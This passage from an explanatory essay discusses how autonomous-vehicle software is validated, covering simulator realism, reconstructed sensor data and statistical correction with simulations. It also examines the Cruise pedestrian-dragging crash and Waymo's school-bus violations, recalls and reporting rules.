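The last column follows the usual way of testing realism, in which one model moves every vehicle, including the car. The model then has the car's next move available when it moves the other vehicles, and it doesn't drive the car into awkward situations. An engineer who relied on that test would expect TrajTok's drivers to hit the car in about one in 100 scenarios, but they hit it in about one in seven on this harder test. Greater realism also didn't always mean better reactions, as MTR's vehicles strayed further from the recorded paths than CTG's but caused far fewer collisions.

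These models remove most of the false crashes, but a simulator can also miss real ones. A simulated driver who reacts instantly would do very well in this test, but would hide the planner's mistakes by braking in time for every careless merge.

### Rebuilding what the sensors would have recorded

Testing perception and planning together in closed loop also requires images and laser returns from wherever the simulated car goes. Simulators such as CARLA generate them with computer graphics, which look different from a real street.

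Newer simulators rebuild the recorded street. A common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts their positions, sizes and colours until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the recordings. It can then render the view from a metre to the left. Cao and colleagues generated their images this way in advance. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes AlpaSim, which renders realistic sensor data during a closed-loop test.

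A rebuilt street can contain only what the sensors recorded, so the space behind the van stays empty unless software guesses what was there. The software also usually needs a labelled box around each moving object to separate it from the background, so a pedestrian without a label may turn into a smear or vanish. That would remove the woman in the dark coat from the test meant to show whether the car detects her. Cao and colleagues also left out recordings with water droplets or lens flare, and discarded streets that were rebuilt badly. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it removes conditions in which perception is likely to fail.

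Learned world models generate the images directly. They are neural networks trained on driving video to predict what the cameras will record next, given the car's steering and braking. They can fill in places no camera recorded, but may do so incorrectly. Bergamini and colleagues mention an early model in which a car could change shape from one frame to the next. Subtler errors, such as a dark coat rendered slightly too bright, would be harder to notice and could make detection easier.

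Engineers can check generated images wherever a real one exists. They generate the view from the recorded position, run the detector on both images and compare the results. In a hypothetical test with 10,000 pedestrians, the detector misses 200 in the real images and 210 in the generated ones. The miss rates are nearly equal, but if only 120 pedestrians are missed in both, the detector finds 80 in the generated images that it missed in the real ones, and misses 90 that it found in the real ones. This check doesn't cover the view from a lane the car never used, unless another car recorded it.

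### Waymo's software in 72 fatal crashes

Closed-loop simulation can also start from crashes that involved no automated car. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 of the fatal crashes that happened from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. They worked out how each vehicle had moved before the crash, then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software.

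In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It prevented the collision in 82% of those and made it less severe in 10%. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and the outcome was much the same as in the original crash.

This is good evidence that the software avoids many mistakes that kill people, but it is a weaker measure of the software's failure rate. By the rule of three, even a perfect result in 52 simulations is compatible with failure in about 6% of such cases. The human drivers were in the sample because they had crashed, so almost any competent replacement would look better. Scanlon and colleagues suggest comparing the software with an attentive human as a future step.

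The sample also can't include situations that people handle easily and the software doesn't. If human drivers always notice a pedestrian whom Waymo's detector would miss, there is no fatal crash in Chandler to reconstruct. Each simulation also produced a single outcome, with no allowance for errors in the reconstruction or variation in the software's performance.

### Checking a simulator against the road

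The most direct check is to run the same drive twice, once on the road and once in simulation. The self-driving truck company Waabi rebuilds real drives as "digital twins" and measures how much the vehicle's simulated path differs from its real one. In March 2025 Waabi announced a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator. Tech Brew (2025) quotes Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, as saying that such agreement across many realistic situations would basically prove there is no difference between the simulator and reality.

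That conclusion is too strong for silent failures. If the truck misses a pedestrian on the pavement during the real drive but detects her in the simulation, it probably drives straight on both times, so the two paths match and comparing them doesn't reveal the miss. Agreement can also be poor in the few situations that matter most, even when the average score is high.

Engineers can instead compare how often failures occur in the simulator and on the road. This works for frequent events such as hard braking, though the totals can match by chance when errors cancel out, such as too few simulated ghost objects and too many simulated late detections. For rare events, the comparison would require many millions of road miles, which the simulator was meant to avoid.

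### Using the simulator to sharpen a road estimate

A simulator doesn't have to be right to be useful, as long as its results rise and fall with the real ones. Statisticians call a related measurement of this kind a control variate. Engineers carry out n drives both on the road and in simulation, and k further drives in simulation only. With F as the result on the road and G as the simulated result,

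corrected average = average of F − β × (average of G over the n drives − average of G over the k drives)

If the n drives were easier than usual according to the simulator, the road average is probably too favourable, and the formula adjusts it. A constant simulator error does not affect the result, because it cancels in the subtraction. Correcting automatic labels with a small human sample works the same way, with β in the role of the weight λ.

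When k is very large, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from F − βG, whose variance is

Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)

This variance is smallest at β = Cov(F, G) / Var(G), where it equals (1 − ρ²) × Var(F) and ρ is the correlation between F and G. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%, so that 100 drives give as precise an estimate as about 526 would without a simulator.

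In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this at the chipmaker Nvidia with a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. They had 138 real passages through intersections, each with a simulated twin, and 781 more in simulation only. They estimated the average nearest distance to another vehicle. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and using the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Road data alone would have required 807 passages for the same precision. More simulated drives would have reduced the variance further, because even a perfect correlation would leave 15% of it with only 781 additional simulations.

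The result was very different for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely it followed commanded speeds in 200 paired tests. The correlation with the simulator was only 0.07, and the variance of the estimate barely changed. They then trained a small network on some of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but it used up pairs that were also needed for the estimate, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

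The method needs real and simulated results for the same drives, but a company may only have road data from old software and simulations of the new version. *X4Val* (2026) extends the method to such unpaired data by training a network to link the two. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that a β chosen from only a few real tests can be too optimistic, so that the interval misses the true value more often than it should.

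### When the failure is rare

The nearest distance to another vehicle is a number that every drive produces. A silent failure either happens or doesn't, and usually it doesn't. For rare events of this kind,

ρ ≈ failures in both / √(failures on the road × failures in simulation)

In the example with rebuilt images, this gives just under 0.6, which leaves about two thirds of the variance even though the miss rates nearly matched. For rarer failures the correlation could be much lower. Suppose a car fails in 100 of a million encounters on the road and in 100 of the same encounters in simulation, but only 20 of the failures occur in both. The correlation is 0.2, and the simulator removes 4% of the variance. The same simulator could easily have a correlation of 0.99 for distances and lane-keeping, because these depend mostly on the layout of the street, which it copies well, whereas a missed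 pedestrian may depend on a reflection or a few laser returns.

A low correlation only makes the estimate less precise. It doesn't bias the estimate, as a wrong traffic model does when engineers weight simulated failures back to a rate. But engineers still need real failures to measure the correlation. If none of the 138 passages contains a failure, F is always zero, so the best β computed from the sample is also zero and the simulator adds nothing to the estimate. Engineers then have to rely on the rule of three. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may not capture rare, serious events. The method also assumes that the drives are a random sample, whereas companies tend to collect the interesting ones.

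One way to get more failures is to take the misses that reviewers have confirmed in the logs, rebuild those scenes and count how many the simulator reproduces. If it reproduces 12 of 20, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 36% to 81%. This estimate is imprecise but far more relevant than agreement on ordinary driving. The 20 scenes contain only misses that somebody noticed, and a simulator might do worse on misses that nobody noticed.

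## 2023 to 2026: driverless fleets and failures found by outsiders

Engineers can test a simulator against real misses only after somebody has noticed them. When the cars had test drivers, the drivers often noticed them. In a driverless fleet, misses have to be noticed by the company, which owns the recordings but can review only some of them, or by people on the street who happen to see or film the car.

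### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired a law firm and an engineering consultancy to investigate, and published their reports. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from those reports.

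The robotaxi struck the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. She had hit the front bumper, but the software classified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of staying where it was. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early only because her body caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

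The consultants found no hardware or software fault. The car sent a short video to remote staff within seconds, so the collision was not silent, but the car was already moving when they connected. The wrong diagnosis raised no alarm, and anyone searching the logs for frontal collisions with pedestrians could have overlooked this one because the software had recorded it as something else.

Outsiders then depended on Cruise to learn what happened after the first impact. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff played or tried to play the full video in those meetings, but nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, and poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. The law firm did not find that Cruise had meant to mislead officials. Smith (2024)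 points out that Cruise's 30-day report to NHTSA did mention the dragging. By then the California DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had failed to disclose what happened after the first impact.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Investigators at least knew that the Cruise crash had happened. In the Waymo school-bus case there was no collision to investigate.

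US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a driverless Waymo car going around one, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its first file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes a car that came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the stop arm.

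The file counts incidents by source. It lists none from the manufacturer and one under "other", the media report. NHTSA still considered it very likely that earlier incidents had occurred, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

In Austin, Texas, all 519 of the school district's buses carried cameras that record passing vehicles. The Atlanta case prompted the district to search its footage for Waymo cars. By early December it had found 20 violations since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A district police officer said no bus driver had reported any of the violations. In one case, a car drove on just after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

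Waymo explained the cause in December in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus might be in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

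These cars had detected the bus and were already yielding to it. If engineers had compared the object list with perfect hindsight labels, they would have found the bus in both. The failure appears only when someone compares what the cars did with what the law required.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | Austin's cameras record 19 violations |
| 22 September | A Waymo car passes the bus in Atlanta |
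| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a software fix across its fleet |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix worked |

The recall report also describes an event on 22 September, found by Waymo's field monitoring, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but the report gives no location and the car in Atlanta had stopped, so this may be a different event. In October, Waymo's engineers identified the cause while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses. Waymo must therefore have been measuring how often this happened, and the rate must have been above zero before the increase. The company has not published the figures or said whether the monitoring or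 the television report prompted the analysis.

### Did the fix work?

On 5 November 2025 Waymo assured Austin ISD that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of the 19 violations had happened since that assurance. It demanded that Waymo stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

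Those five violations are weak evidence that the fix failed. The last was on 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the update until the 17th, so some or all of the cars involved may have been running the old software. The five violations that Austin counted between then and mid-January are better evidence of whether the fix worked. Allowing for holidays, that period had about five and a half school weeks, so the rate was roughly 0.9 a week, compared with 1.5 before. If the rate had stayed at 1.5, the chance of seeing five or fewer violations would still have been about one in six.

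In early December, Waymo and the district also staged a four-hour test in a district parking lot, using two Waymo cars and seven school buses. The district's transportation director said there were two or three more violations after the test, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

NHTSA opened its query because "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The fix therefore did not eliminate the behaviour, but the rate of incidents may still have fallen. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 13 weeks before the fix and 30 in the 50 weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60%, and the rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet was growing. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA marked the total and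 the number from Waymo as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Some of the early violations may have had a cause other than the August software change. When Waymo linked 12 citations to that change, Austin alone had already recorded 19 violations. Atlanta's schools counted nine going back to May 2025, and any from before August can't be due to the change.

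Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If its cars in Austin had kept illegally passing school buses 0.9 times a week, we would expect about 18 violations in the school weeks between then and November, so zero is very unlikely to be luck. This is good evidence that the cars have improved in Austin, provided Waymo still drives there at school times and the district still checks its footage as before. It is much weaker evidence of improvement in cities where nobody films the buses.

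### The car that asked

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later cases. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one behind it.

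Perception software had not simply missed the bus here. The car was unsure and reported it, which makes the question a kind of alarm, and a person cancelled the alarm by mistake. When a car relies on remote staff, its coverage depends on them as well:

coverage = share of failures in which the car asks × share of those questions that staff answer correctly

If the car asks staff for help in 90% of the cases where it would otherwise go wrong, and they answer correctly 95% of the time, coverage is 85.5%. Waymo has not published either figure.

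The wrong answer also makes the event look like a success in the log, which shows a stop, a question and a human confirmation that the car could proceed. If engineers used remote answers as reference labels, they would mark this event as correct. The NTSB could identify the error because the bus had its own cameras. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents.

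### Bus cameras as a reference

Unlike most of the references that engineers use, the bus cameras share no sensors, software or training data with the car, and they film the scene from the other side. The same cause is therefore unlikely to produce errors in both the car and the cameras, except perhaps in very bad weather.

They have errors too, however. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that software selects the clips that appear to contain a violation, the camera company's staff filter them, and the district's police decide which ones deserve a citation. Each step can discard a real violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Atlanta's reports depended on people catching the cars in the act. Since Austin's bus drivers had reported none of the first 20 cases there, Atlanta's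 count of nine may be considerably too low.

The larger gap is that the district can't calculate how often Waymo cars fail to stop for its buses. The cameras select vehicles that fail to stop, so the district knows how many Waymo cars passed its buses illegally but not how many waited. Waymo's chief safety officer has said only that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

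Human drivers passed the same buses in large numbers. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August when Waymo's count stood at 19, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo therefore accounted for about one violation in 350. Whether its cars were better or worse than other drivers depends on how many of the encounters were theirs:

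relative rate = share of violations ÷ share of encounters

| Waymo's share of encounters with stopped buses | Waymo's violation rate, compared with all drivers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.28 times |
| 1 in 350 | The same |
| 1 in 3,500 | 10 times |
| 1 in 23,000 | 65 times |

Estimates of how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers around school buses vary widely. Waymo says its cars do better. Koopman's rough calculation makes them "perhaps 10x worse". An article in School Transportation News puts the figure at 65 times worse, because one in four Waymo cars had passed a bus illegally, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles. The last comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi on the road all day meets far more buses than a car that is parked most of the day. If it meets 20 times as many, the ratio falls from 65 to about 3.

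In December 2025 NHTSA told Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to state how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, much as the agency later asked Tesla for its miles. The answer is not public. The district could estimate Waymo's share of encounters itself if its cameras keep footage of ordinary stops. Staff would watch a random sample and count the Waymo cars among the vehicles that waited. If one encounter in 350 involves a Waymo car, they would need to check about 35,000 encounters to find 100 of them, so the checking would be better done by software that can recognise the car's roof sensors.

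Even without a denominator, the footage could show how well Waymo monitors its own fleet. NHTSA also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident. Suppose that Waymo's monitoring had already flagged 12 of Austin's 19 violations before a citation or a news report arrived. Its monitoring would then have a coverage of about 63%, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 81%. If it had also flagged 3 violations that the cameras missed, the calculation for comparing two sensors' lists would apply:

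total violations ≈ 15 × 19 / 12 ≈ 24

The two lists together contain 22 violations, so both would have missed about 2. The assumption that the lists are independent is more believable here than for two sensors on the same car. It could still fail, for example if both lists miss violations in which the car rolls past just as the stop arm begins to extend.

Outside cameras can measure only the failures they happen to film. They miss a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on a street without buses, and a fleet could perform very well around buses and poorly elsewhere.

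### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 included more failures that did not involve a crash. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's recall notice. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the incidents happened in April and May around Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

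In November, California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of such incidents, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

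A closed lane is harder to monitor than a school bus in one respect, because construction zones don't usually have cameras that identify every vehicle that drives in. Waymo also hasn't published the number of closures its cars handled correctly. In another recall, in May, the problem was again the car's response rather than its detection. On faster roads, a car could detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

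### What companies have to report

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. When a crash occurs, the agency can learn of it quickly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The order also covers slight contact. In one report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a turning school bus scraped a stationary Waymo car.

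The order does not cover a Waymo car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA's request to Waymo had separate instructions for incidents "not reportable" under it. The agency's earlier evidence had also come mostly from crashes. In July 2025 it closed a 14-month investigation of 22 Waymo incidents, 17 of them collisions, and found no systemic safety violations, according to Husch Blackwell (2025). The following month, Waymo released the software that caused the school-bus problem.

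California's 2026 rules add hard braking and stuck cars to the events manufacturers must report. Since July 2026, California police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The table shows how the rules apply when nobody is on board.

| Event | US crash order | California |
|---|---|---|
| A school bus scrapes a stationary robotaxi | Reported | Reported |
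| A robotaxi on a 40 mph road brakes hard for an object that isn't there | Only if a crash follows | Reported |
| A robotaxi passes children getting off a bus, without contact | Not reported | Only if an officer issues a notice |
| A robotaxi enters a closed lane and drives out again | Not reported | Only if an officer issues a notice |
| A robotaxi fails to detect a pedestrian and passes half a metre away | Not reported | Not reported, unless an officer sees a violation |

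US manufacturers must also file a report once they determine that a vehicle has a safety defect. This requirement covers failures without a crash, but the manufacturer decides whether a defect exists. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus behaviour in October 2025, and its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after outsiders had published the videos.

A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving goes further. It would require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, report serious safety events promptly and report regularly on performance. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the forum that adopts international vehicle rules, with a vote planned for June. The regulation would not automatically apply in the United States, which does not take part in the UN's system of vehicle approvals.

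Such a rule could bring cases like the school buses to a regulator sooner, because it covers more than crashes. But a manufacturer still could not report a miss that its monitoring overlooked.

### Safety performance indicators

A company can also decide in advance which events would show that its safety argument is wrong, and count them. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for this. It centers on a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. A safety performance indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as it stands, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the company has to find out why.

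For example, a company might claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. If its cars encountered 3,000 stopped buses a week (an invented figure), the claim would mean no more than about 0.3 violations a week, or 1.2 in four weeks. Austin alone averaged 1.5 a week, or six in four weeks. If the claim were true, the chance of six or more would be below 1 in 500, so the company would know within a month that something was wrong.

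Crashes would take far longer to reveal the same problem. If one illegal pass in 1,000 ended with a car hitting a child, then at 1.5 passes a week the first such collision would happen after nearly 13 years on average. A record of 24 passes without a collision shows only that fewer than about one pass in nine leads to a collision.

Koopman, who wrote the first draft of UL 4600, has long argued for such indicators. He considers the school-bus case awkward for Waymo under either of two explanations. If the cars had been passing buses all along, Waymo either did not know or did not act until others published the evidence. If a new release caused the behaviour, the safe miles driven with earlier software had not shown how the new version would behave around a school bus. The recall report supports the second explanation for at least some of the violations. Koopman also suggests a system similar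 to penalty points on a human driver's licence, in which repeated violations would force a company to suspend service in the situations where they occurred.

Operators prefer to be judged by crash outcomes. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it pointed out that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The recall report adds that the cars' ability to detect people and avoid collisions remained fully functional while they passed the buses. The case for judging them this way is reasonable, because people want to prevent injuries, and a traffic violation can be dangerous or nearly harmless. Human drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States. If robotaxis are safer overall, suspending them at school times could lead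 to more injuries, because some passengers would ride with human drivers instead.

The crash record is better evidence than indicators of whether the service as a whole does more good than harm, but it comes too late to judge last week's software update. UL 4600 lets companies choose the measurements and thresholds for their indicators and doesn't require them to publish the results, so a company could choose indicators it expects to pass. A low count of violations also doesn't prove that injuries are rare unless someone has shown that the two are related.

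An indicator also has to detect the events it counts, and some can do so from the car's own data. If a pedestrian first appears on the car's object list when she is 10 metres ahead on an open street, she was almost certainly visible earlier. Counting such late detections therefore reveals some misses, but not those in which the pedestrian never appears on the list.
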